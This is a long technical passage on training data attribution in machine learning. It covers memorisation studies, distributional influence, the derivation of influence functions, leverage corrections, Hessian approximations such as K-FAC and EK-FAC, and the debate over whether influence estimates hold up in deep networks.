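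The estimate also differs slightly from the leave-one-out effect because it averages the effect of adding an image to random selections of the others, rather than to all of them. For example, if an image has a near-duplicate, the duplicate is missing from about 30% of the selections. In those, the image may matter even though removing it from the full dataset would change nothing.

Feldman and Zhang first measured memorisation, which they defined as the influence of a training image on the model's answer for that same image. A value near 1 means that models label the image correctly if they trained on it and almost never otherwise. On ImageNet, the images with values near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of the training images had a value of at least 0.3, and removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same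 number at random.

They then searched for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the probability of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15, and found 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these were paired with only one training image. The two images in a pair usually looked alike. When the increase was above 0.4, they were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

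Feldman and Zhang checked the pairs by removing every training image in them from CIFAR-100 and retraining 100 times. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. Two searches for pairs, each with its own 2,000 models, also gave fairly consistent results. They found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set appeared in the other.

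Feldman and Zhang's explanation is that such datasets contain many rare kinds of image. If only one training photograph shows a bee from an odd angle, a model has to memorise its label to recognise a similar photograph later, and during training the model cannot distinguish useful rare examples from mislabelled ones. The result means that some single examples have large, repeatable effects, even though most effects may be too small to measure. But the search covered only pairs within a class, so it could not find cases like Koh and Liang's, where photographs of dogs helped a model to recognise a fish.

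They also tried training the whole network once on all the data, then retraining only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. With this method, they found only 38 CIFAR-100 images with a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer removed little of its effect.

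### Examples that change the spread of outcomes

An average can miss an example's effect. Suppose a model answers 4 in every run when trained with a certain example, but without it answers 2 in half of the runs and 6 in the other half. The mean answer is still 4, although every model's answer has changed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define distributional influence as the difference between the distribution of outcomes from training with the example and the distribution from training without it. One can measure this difference by the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the outcomes of one distribution to turn it into the other.

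The first demonstration is a regression task in which a network fits a curve to points with a single input. Removing one point, x₃₀, shifted the mean prediction for a chosen input more than removing any other. Removing x₃₁ shifted the mean only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with each other, which gave it the largest Wasserstein influence. The second demonstration, on handwritten digits, used influence functions to choose training images whose removal should reduce the variance while leaving the mean nearly unchanged, and retraining confirmed the prediction. The same framework also provides a new derivation of influence functions.

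To see how often the definitions disagree, they ranked random subsets of the training data by the effect of removing them under each definition. The rankings by mean and by variance shared 8% of their top tenth for the concrete data and 11% for the digits, about what chance would produce. The rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance shared 47% and 54%. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because it takes many runs to estimate a small change in variance.

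Measuring a different behaviour can sometimes reveal the same effect. In the case with answers of 2 and 6, suppose the right answer is 4 and we measure the squared error instead of the answer itself. The average squared error is then 0 with the training example and 4 without it, so the change would show up in an ordinary expected effect.

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) gives a case in which removing either of two training examples raises accuracy by the same amount on average. Removing the first always raises it by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by a full point, but only in one run out of ten. A developer who will retrain once should probably remove the first, while one who will train many models and keep the best has more to gain from removing the second.

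They define influence through a hypothesis test, which measures how well someone who sees the result of a training run could tell whether the example was in the data. They argue that a single number, μ, is enough to describe this because training consists of very many small steps. μ is the distance between two bell curves that each have a standard deviation of 1. An effect of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to a μ of 0.02, and the best possible guess from one run would then be right 50.4% of the time. μ is a poor description of a large effect that appears in one run out of ten, because such an effect doesn't look like a shifted bell curve.

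Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the f-INE method estimates it from one. It repeatedly compares the query's gradient with the gradients of random batches that do or do not contain the example. In a test with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data. The top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained over 60% of them, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. Across three seeds, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less than LESS's, relative to their size. These are useful properties, but the test checked whether the scores found the biased instructions, not whether they matched the effects of removing single examples and retraining.

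### Does an average explain the deployed model?

A released language model is the product of one training run. If someone asks why that model gave a certain answer, an average over thousands of runs that never took place may seem beside the point. Suppose the released toy model was trained on the numbers in the order 1, 2, 3, 10. The 3 raised the answer by 0.44 in that run, and knowing that it lowers the answer by 0.04 on average over all possible orders doesn't help explain the result.

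One alternative is to replay the original run with the same seed and batches, leaving out only the example being studied. This gives a definite answer, but Nguyen, Seo and Oh point out that the model trained without the example is ambiguous even if we treat the deployed model as fixed. The replay could leave a gap in the batch, fill it with another example or move the later examples up, and each choice could produce a different model. An effect that changes sign when the batches change slightly is also a poor explanation, because it depends as much on accidents of the run as on the example's content.

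Another approach is to continue training the finished model with and without the example. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) describes experiments that do this at a tenth of the original learning rate and in 100 different data orders. Further training changes a model even with every example included, so the researchers also subtract an estimate of that change. This approach does concern the deployed model, but it measures how much that model still depends on the example, which can differ from how much the example contributed during the original run.

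The average effect across retraining runs is most useful for deciding what to do next. A developer who removes a suspect document and retrains will get a new model with new random choices, so the average effect is the right forecast, preferably given with its spread. The average also suits general claims, such as that a certain kind of document tends to make models ruder.

We can also learn something about a single model from an average if the effect is large. Suppose that 90 out of 100 models classify a test image correctly when a certain photograph is in the training data, and 50 out of 100 do without it. If we pair each run with its counterpart trained without the photograph, at least 40 of the 90 successes must become failures, and at most 50 can. So if the deployed model classified the image correctly, the probability that it needed the photograph is between 44% and 56%. The photograph's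 influence here is 0.4, which is about as high as Feldman and Zhang found outside near-duplicates and photographs from the same series, and even then the probability is close to one half.

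## Influence functions: the first-order estimate of removing an example

An influence function estimates how removing a training example would change a particular trained model, without retraining it. It calculates how fast the parameters would move if the example's weight in the training loss changed slightly, then extrapolates linearly to zero weight. The calculation needs two gradients and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move.

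### The derivation

Take a model whose parameters θ̂ minimise R, the average loss on n training examples. Assume that R is smooth and strictly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Koh and Liang give one example a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimises

R(θ) + ε L(θ)

where L is the loss on that example. At the new lowest point, θₑ, the gradient of this sum must be zero:

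∇R(θₑ) + ε ∇L(θₑ) = 0

If ε is small, θₑ lies close to θ̂. The gradient of R is zero at θ̂, and over a short distance it grows by the Hessian, H, times the distance moved. The gradient of L changes over that distance too, but ε multiplies the change and makes it negligible. Writing g for the gradient of L at θ̂, we get

H (θₑ − θ̂) + ε g ≈ 0, so θₑ − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then shift by about (1/n) H⁻¹ g. The last step is the chain rule. If v is the gradient of the measured behaviour on the query, a small shift in the parameters changes that behaviour by v times the shift:

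estimated effect of removal = (1/n) vᵀ H⁻¹ g

In the toy model, the slope of the average loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in m, so H is 2. The slope of the loss on the 10 is −12. The estimated change in the answer from removing the 10 is therefore ¼ × ½ × (−12) = −1.5, which would move it from 4 to 2.5. The true answer without the 10 is 2. For the query 2, the slope of the loss is 4, so the estimated change in loss is 4 × (−1.5) = −6.

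Scores based on adding weight to an example have the opposite sign to the removal estimate, and some are not divided by n. Koh and Liang's version, −vᵀH⁻¹g, is +24 here. Sindlinger and colleagues flip the sign to match removal, which would give −24 before they normalise the gradients. Dividing −24 by n gives the −6 above.

Koh and Liang also use these steps to estimate the effect of changing an example instead of removing it. The training gradient in the formula then becomes the difference between the old and new gradients. If the 10 was a slip for 1.0, correcting it should move the answer by −2.25, from 4 to 1.75, which is exactly right. They used this version to choose changes, too small to see, to the training images of a network that told dogs from fish. For 335 of the 591 test images that the original model had classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the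 retrained model's answer.

### What each factor does

The training gradient, g, measures how strongly an example pulls on the parameters. An example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, so it scores zero on every query. If the toy data also contained a 4, the model's answer would still be 4, and removing the added 4 would change nothing. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident of the right label. When Koh and Liang left this factor out for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, they overestimated the influence of many training images.

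The query gradient, v, translates a shift in the parameters into a change in behaviour, but it can miss large effects. On the query 4, the toy model's loss is zero, its minimum, so v is zero and every training example gets a score of zero. But removing the 10 would change the answer to 2 and raise the loss from 0 to 4. Measuring the answer instead of the loss avoids this problem, because the answer's gradient is 1 everywhere.

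The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain the parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The query has a slope of 1 along both. Example A has a gradient of 2 on the first parameter, and example B has a gradient of 0.5 on the second. A's gradient is four times as large, but vᵀH⁻¹g is 0.2 for A and 5 for B, because the rest of the data barely constrains the second parameter.

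Leaving out the inverse Hessian can also give the estimate the wrong sign. In the classifier of 1s and 7s, it made every training 7 look helpful for recognising a test 7 and every training 1 look harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of any two images can't be negative either. With the inverse Hessian included, many training 7s turned out to be harmful, including some that the model treated as very different from the test image.

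### Leverage, and why the estimate falls short

Removing the 10 removes both its gradient and its share of the curvature. The toy model's training loss, summed over the four examples, has a curvature of 8, and each example contributes 2. The influence function divides the gradient of −12 by the full 8 and estimates a shift of −1.5. The curvature after the removal is 6, and dividing −12 by 6 gives the true shift of −2.

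An example's leverage is its share of the curvature in the direction of its gradient, here 2/8, or 1/4. Dividing the estimated shift by one minus the leverage gives the exact answer, −1.5 / (1 − 1/4) = −2. The estimate for correcting the 10 to a 1 was already exact because changing the number doesn't change the curvature.

Using the curvature of the remaining data is equivalent to taking a Newton step, a standard optimisation update that moves the parameters to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss. If the loss is quadratic, as in the toy model, one step reaches the retrained parameters.

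The correction applies to the parameters, but the score can still have a second error because it treats the query's slope as constant. The table shows both for removing the 10.

| Query | True change in loss | Influence function | With corrected shift | Loss recalculated at corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −4 |
| 10 | +28 | +18 | +24 | +28 |

For the query 2, correcting the shift makes the score less accurate. The influence function underestimates how far the answer moves and overestimates how much the loss falls per unit of movement, and these errors partly cancel. The estimated change of −6 is also impossible, because the loss starts at 4 and a squared error cannot fall below zero.

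Leverage matters most for examples that a model fits well only because it trained on them. Suppose only one example's loss depends on a parameter b. That loss is (b − 10)², and a weak penalty of 0.01b² pulls b towards zero. Training gives b = 9.90, a nearly perfect fit. The influence function estimates that removing the example would lower b by 0.10, but b would actually fall to 0. The example supplies 99% of the curvature, and dividing the estimate by one minus the example's exact leverage gives the correct drop of 9.90. A score near zero can therefore mean either that an example is redundant or that the model has memorised it.

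### How accurate the estimate is in convex models

Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with retraining in a favourable case. They trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, and picked a test image that the model misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on the test image, they retrained the model without that training image and measured the change in the test image's loss. The estimated changes closely matched the actual ones.

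Low leverage helps explain this success. In linear and logistic regression, the leverages of all the examples add up to at most the number of parameters, so the average leverage in this experiment was at most 7,840 / 55,000, or 0.14. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, would have lowered it further. In the toy model, the average leverage is 0.25.

Influence estimates can be inaccurate even for a convex loss if it has sharp corners. Koh and Liang also trained a linear support vector machine, whose loss is zero up to a certain point and then rises in a straight line. The second derivative of this loss does not reflect how close an example lies to the corner, so the estimates greatly exaggerated the effects of removal. When they rounded off the corner for the calculation but kept the same trained model, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95 across the 100 most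 influential images.

The effect of removing examples is harder to estimate for models with many parameters relative to their training data. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) propose dividing each example's estimated shift by one minus its leverage. For logistic regression, this takes little more computation than the ordinary estimate, because every example's leverage can be computed from the same inverse Hessian. They tested the method on five image, email and sound classification tasks, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and refitting the model. The rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes in nearly every case, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated them.

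Because the rescaling factor is always above 1, ordinary influence functions underestimate the shift even when they rank examples well. The ranking holds if all examples have similar leverage, as in the toy model, but can be wrong if leverages differ. In a task of distinguishing cats from dogs, with 9,600 photographs and 2,048 features, ordinary influence functions ranked groups of removed photographs in the wrong order, and the rescaled version did not. The difference between the methods also depended on the ratio of data to parameters. On film reviews, the two methods agreed when there were far more reviews than features, but the ordinary estimates got worse as Rubinstein and Hopkins cut the number of reviews.

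Stronger regularisation also made the two methods' results more similar, because the penalty adds curvature that remains when an example is removed. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) cites an earlier study by Koh and colleagues in which estimated and actual effects became more strongly correlated as regularisation increased.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, work out how the errors grow. They consider logistic regression with d random features and n examples, where n is much larger than both d² and the square of the number removed. If one example goes, the typical errors in the parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are

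Newton step: d / n²

influence function: d^(3/2) / n²

The influence function's error is thus about √d times larger, or ten times for a model with 100 features. The shift is about √d / n in this setting, so the influence function's relative error is about d / n, which is the average leverage.

Earlier guarantees required strong curvature even at parameters far from the trained model's. Logistic regression doesn't meet this requirement because its loss flattens as the parameters grow. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee requires the loss to be well behaved only near the Newton step. Their rates still come from artificial Gaussian data, although an experiment on film reviews showed the same advantage for the Newton step. When they removed many random examples at once, even the rescaled estimates were too small and had to be multiplied by a further n / (n − k), where k is the number of examples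 removed.

A Newton step requires a new inverse Hessian for each set of removed examples, so ordinary influence functions take much less computation. *TRAK* (2023) starts from the Newton step for logistic regression and adapts it to deep networks.

### Making the inverse Hessian affordable

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian H would have about 15 quadrillion entries and take some 60 petabytes just to store at four bytes each. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by computing only the product H⁻¹v, where v is the query's gradient, instead of the full inverse. They compute this product once per query and then multiply it by each training gradient.

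An iterative solver finds that product by repeatedly correcting a guess r. At each step, it computes Hr and subtracts a small multiple of Hr − v from r. Computing Hr takes about as much computation as computing a gradient and does not require storing H. Koh and Liang used LiSSA, a version that estimates Hr from randomly sampled examples. In their digit experiment, ten repeats of 5,000 steps closely matched the exact calculation.

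Flat directions make such solvers slow. With a step size of 0.05 in the two-parameter example, each step halves the error along the first parameter but reduces it by only 0.5% along the second. After 100 steps from a guess of zero, the first value is essentially exact, but the second has reached only 39% of its correct value.

#### Gauss–Newton curvature and damping

In a neural network, the loss may still curve downwards in some directions at the end of training, in which case the derivation no longer holds. Researchers commonly replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the model's outputs as linear in the parameters and has no negative curvature for the usual losses. They then add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that none is zero. Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01 directly to the Hessian of a small convolutional network. When they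 removed images and continued training, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

Damping also changes the scores. In the two-parameter example, a little damping halves B's score, and a lot of it puts A first:

| Damping, λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Identity in place of H | 2.00 | 0.50 |

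The last row gives gradient similarity, which treats the Hessian as the identity matrix and takes the least compute of the approximations. Very strong damping produces the same ranking, because λ is then much larger than the differences in curvature. Wang and colleagues show that stopping an iterative solver early, after J steps of size α, is roughly equivalent to adding extra damping of 1/(αJ).

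Some methods are more sensitive to the damping value than others. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied the damping from 0.005 to 0.1 for small classifiers of digits and clothing. The rank correlation with retraining stayed nearly the same for two of the four methods tested and varied more for the other two.

#### Random projection

Random projection reduces the size of the gradients, and therefore of the Hessian, before any inversion. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix, which turns millions of numbers into perhaps a few thousand, each a mixture of the originals. The usual justification is a theorem that such projections approximately preserve the distances between vectors.

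Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that preserving distances does not guarantee an accurate inverse. In the earlier example, mixing the two parameters in equal parts leaves a single direction with a curvature of about 5. The scores become 0.40 for A and 0.10 for B, which reverses their order, because the flat and steep directions are no longer separate.

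Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, the projection needs at least as many dimensions as there are independent directions with curvature. In a large network this is typically about the number of training examples, which is too many for the projection to be useful. With damping, the requirement depends on the effective dimension, which is the sum, over all directions, of the curvature divided by the curvature plus λ. In the two-parameter example with λ = 1, the directions contribute 0.91 and 0.09, so the effective dimension is 1. However, the guarantee applies to the damped score, so if damping has removed the effect of B, an accurate projection will reproduce that mistake.

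Projection can also introduce error for new queries. Part of a new query's gradient may lie outside the span of the training examples' gradients. This part doesn't affect the exact score, but projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient. The resulting error shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of dimensions kept.

#### Kronecker factorisation

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, uses the structure of a neural network. It treats each layer separately and ignores the curvature that links layers. Within a layer, the gradient of a weight is the product of the input to that weight and a signal passed back from the output. The curvature therefore involves the average of the products of inputs and signals. K-FAC replaces this with the product of two separate averages:

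average of (aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ) ≈ (average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (average of ssᵀ)

Here a is the layer's vector of inputs, s is its vector of returned signals, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Inverting the right-hand side only requires inverting the two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the small matrices have two million entries in total, compared with a trillion in the full matrix.

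The replacement would be exact if inputs and signals were independent. Suppose an input and its signal are both 1 on half of the examples and both 0 on the rest. The true average of their squared product is 1/2, but K-FAC multiplies 1/2 by 1/2 and gets 1/4, so its inverse is twice as large as it should be. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one directly, which would give 1/2 in this example.

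### Does better curvature give better attribution?

A more accurate Hessian does not necessarily improve the scores, because the formula also relies on other approximations. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough that the full Hessian could be computed. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and retrained them about 5,000 times per setting. They measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between summed attribution scores and the behaviour of models retrained on random subsets.

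The scores generally improved as the curvature approximation became more accurate. The full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix with each layer treated separately, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. For an eight-layer network, Hong and colleagues also measured how much each approximation contributed to the error in the inverse and to the total fall in LDS.

| Approximation added | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of fall in LDS, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of fall in LDS, 1,000 epochs |
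|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton in place of Hessian | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Treating layers separately | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC in place of EK-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Hong and colleagues say the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC causes most of the approximation error and most of the fall in LDS. In this network, that holds for the error at 10 epochs but not for the LDS. Early in training, the Gauss–Newton matrix closely matched the Hessian, yet the small difference between them accounted for most of the fall in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the links between layers lowered the LDS most, although it contributed only 8% of the error. An approximation can therefore be close to the Hessian overall and still lose information that matters for attribution.

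To test larger models, Wang and colleagues combined two existing techniques in a method called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC estimate and improves it with an iterative solver, using EK-FAC to take larger steps in flat directions. ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps, whereas ordinary solvers can need thousands. Its influence estimates reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many tests, and averaging the scores of several trained models often raised this to 0.6. The gain over EK-FAC was largest for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6 and EK-FAC 0.25. EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers.

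They then examined which directions the scores depended on. For classifiers of digits and clothing, keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. As the solver ran, the LDS kept rising after the high-curvature directions had converged, because the low-curvature ones were still improving. Damping, early stopping and some kinds of projection suppress the low-curvature directions, so using these methods for numerical convenience can make the scores less accurate.

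Zhu and Cangelosi favour EK-FAC over LiSSA for large models, arguing that its error is much smaller and it needs no repeated refinement. But their error analysis assumes that EK-FAC finds the right directions and gets only the curvature along them wrong. Hong and colleagues found that EK-FAC's directions moved further from the true ones as networks got deeper, and remeasuring the curvature along a wrong direction cannot correct the direction itself.

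Evidence from language models is more mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from EK-FAC's correction and used plain K-FAC, but they tested whether scores recovered relevant training text, not whether the scores predicted the results of retraining. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) did test predictions, using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.257. TrackStar, which compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from the compressed versions, scored 0.184. MAGIC, which uses unrolled differentiation instead of the curvature at the end of training, scored 0.983.

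## What influence functions measure in a neural network

The formula for influence functions is derived for models at the single lowest point of their training loss. Neural networks rarely meet this condition, but the formula still produces a score for every training example. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2020 about what those scores mean, and some have turned to methods that track the training run instead of using only the finished model.

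### The assumptions a neural network breaks

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum, that training reaches it, that the Hessian is invertible at that minimum, and that removing an example changes the model only slightly.

A neural network has many sets of parameter values with equally low loss, and where training ends depends on where it starts. Suppose, as before, that a parameter b affects only one training example's loss, (b − 10)², but now there is no penalty on b. Training moves b from 0 to 10. If we remove the example and retrain from scratch, b stays at 0 because the remaining loss doesn't depend on it. If we instead continue training the finished model without the example, b stays at 10. The influence function predicts no change, because the example's gradient is zero at b = 10. This prediction is correct for continued training but misses the whole effect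 of retraining from scratch.

Developers also tend to stop training early, to save compute or avoid overfitting. Suppose we stop the toy model that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 after three steps, when its answer is 3.5. If we then remove the 1 and train until the answer settles, it rises to 5. But 0.5 of that rise would have happened with the 1 still included, because training went on longer.

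The Hessian of a network usually has no inverse, because some directions in parameter space have no curvature. If the toy model's answer were the sum of two parameters, we could raise one and lower the other by the same amount without changing any output. Damping makes the Hessian invertible, but it also changes what the influence function measures, because it amounts to penalising the model for moving away from its present parameters.

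Removing one of 60,000 images barely changes the weights on the data, but it can still change the model a lot. In the case of b, any positive weight on the training example, however small, eventually takes b to 10, while a weight of exactly zero leaves it at 0. This jump can't be predicted from the slope at full weight.

The formula also doesn't account for when the model trained on an example. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that this matters for models trained in stages, such as a language model trained on general text and then on selected data. Influence functions computed on the combined data assume that the final parameters are optimal for both stages, but the model may have forgotten part of what it learned in the first.

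### The fragility debate

Koh and Liang's successful test on a neural network used a model with only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the estimates are accurate in other networks. They removed training examples one at a time, retrained briefly from the finished model each time, and calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in the loss on a test example.

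They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a network small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The correlation was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a form of regularisation, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

They then studied image classifiers. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, calculated over the 40 training images estimated to influence it most.

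| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the deeper networks had lower correlations on both datasets. Weight decay raised the correlation for every MNIST network but lowered it for three of the five CIFAR-10 networks. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 training images, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be noise. For the small network on MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it was considerably lower for training images with less estimated influence.

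On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. But here the measured effects were unreliable. When they trained the original model for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one training image, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence against influence functions.

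Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the failure was partly due to the tests. They ran the Iris experiment 50 times, found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, and attributed the earlier trend to a lack of repetition. However, they computed influence using only the network's last layer, so the result doesn't show that estimates using all the layers of a deep network are equally robust. Their correlations also fell sharply as the networks grew on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

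They had two objections to the method of testing. First, retraining from the finished model may not measure a small local change. On MNIST, the test loss jumped around during retraining, which suggests that the model had left the minimum where it started. This is a good reason to doubt the measured effects. Second, rank correlation can be misleading. In one of their examples it was about 0.85 even though the estimated effects were far from the true ones. But a measure that overstates agreement would make influence functions look better than they are, so it can't explain the low correlations.

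### Where the gap from retraining comes from

Bae and colleagues (2022) divided the gap between retraining and the influence estimate into five parts. They started with retraining from scratch and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence function.

| Change made | Resulting difference |
|---|---|
| Start from the trained parameters, not from a new initialisation | Warm-start gap |
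| Penalise movement away from the trained parameters, as damping does | Proximity gap |
| Train towards the model's own predictions instead of the original labels | Non-convergence gap |
| Replace the objective with its local approximation | Linearisation error |
| Solve the resulting equations approximately | Solver error |

The first three changes define a different target, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

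(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θ̂) − (1/n) L(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

where θ̂ is the trained model, converged or not, L is the loss on the removed example, and λ is the damping. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on training example i has moved from the trained model's output. For squared error, it is simply the squared difference between the two. The PBRF therefore keeps the model's predictions and parameters close to what they were, while raising the loss on one example. The question it answers is how this particular model would change if it had to undo its fit to that example while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

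The toy model stopped at 3.5 shows how much the choice of question matters. The table gives four answers for what would happen without the 1. In the first row, the other numbers each keep their original weight of a quarter.

| Calculation | Model's answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same three steps without the 1 | 3.78 | +0.28 |
| Continue from 3.5 without the 1 until the answer settles | 5.00 | +1.50 |
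| PBRF, without damping | 4.33 | +0.83 |
| Influence function | 4.125 | +0.625 |

The influence function is closest to the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The remaining difference comes from the 1's leverage, which is ¼. Dividing 0.625 by 1 − ¼ gives 0.83.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on MNIST. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with those from three kinds of retraining. The table shows the rank correlations.

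| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

For logistic regression, all five differences were small. For a two-layer language model, stopping early contributed most to the gap. Training for longer reduced the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced all five. Damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, and depth had no strong effect. These results cast further doubt on width and depth as general causes of failure.

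The near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch probably overstate the problem, since the effect of removing one example is small and noisy in any single comparison. The high correlations with the PBRF also need careful interpretation, because Bae and colleagues built the PBRF from the same modifications that influence functions make. These correlations do show that the linear approximation works well near the trained model, but nobody trains a model by minimising the PBRF. The PBRF can help find mislabelled examples, as their experiments confirmed, but it can't determine whether a model would have learned a fact without a certain document. In the example with b, the PBRF leaves b at 10, but b would be 0 in a model that never saw the training example.

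Schioppa and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, also found that influence functions become less accurate as fine-tuning continues and the altered model diverges from the original. A prediction that is correct for the next few steps may not be very useful for predicting the model's behaviour thousands of steps later.

### Influence functions without convexity

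Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed in 2025 that the influence function also arises without a unique minimum. They started from unrolled differentiation. If rₜ is the rate at which the parameters after t steps change as an example's weight is reduced, then

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + (η/B) gₜ

Here η is the step size, B is the batch size, Hₜ is the Hessian on the current batch, and gₜ is the example's gradient. The last term appears only when the batch contains the example. The first term carries earlier effects forward, shrinking them in directions where the loss curves upwards.

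In the toy model, each step halves the effect carried over from earlier steps. After three steps, unrolled differentiation estimates that removing the 1 would raise the answer by 0.281. The true rise is 0.279, while the influence function gives 0.625. If training continues, the unrolled estimate settles at 0.75, the same value the influence function gives for the converged model.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that something similar happens for losses with many minima. If a run of stochastic gradient descent ends at a local minimum, the unrolled derivative approaches the influence function at that minimum, plus a possible component in the flat directions. The proof needs several conditions:

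- The loss has bounded, smoothly varying derivatives, and the parameters and their derivatives stay bounded during training.
- The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The example's gradient has no component along the flat directions at the minimum.
- Any curvature that isn't zero stays above some fixed positive value.
- Paths that start near the minima converge to them quickly enough.

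If training ends at a saddle point instead, where the loss curves down in some direction, the derivative can grow without limit.

In another test on the concrete data, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 90% late in training. The flat directions had almost no effect on the predictions. This justifies influence functions better than the original derivation did, at least for runs that come close to a minimum, though not for models that stop long before then. The justification also covers only the derivative, so it doesn't resolve the example with b. There, the derivative of the whole run also approaches zero, although removing the training example and retraining changes b by 10.

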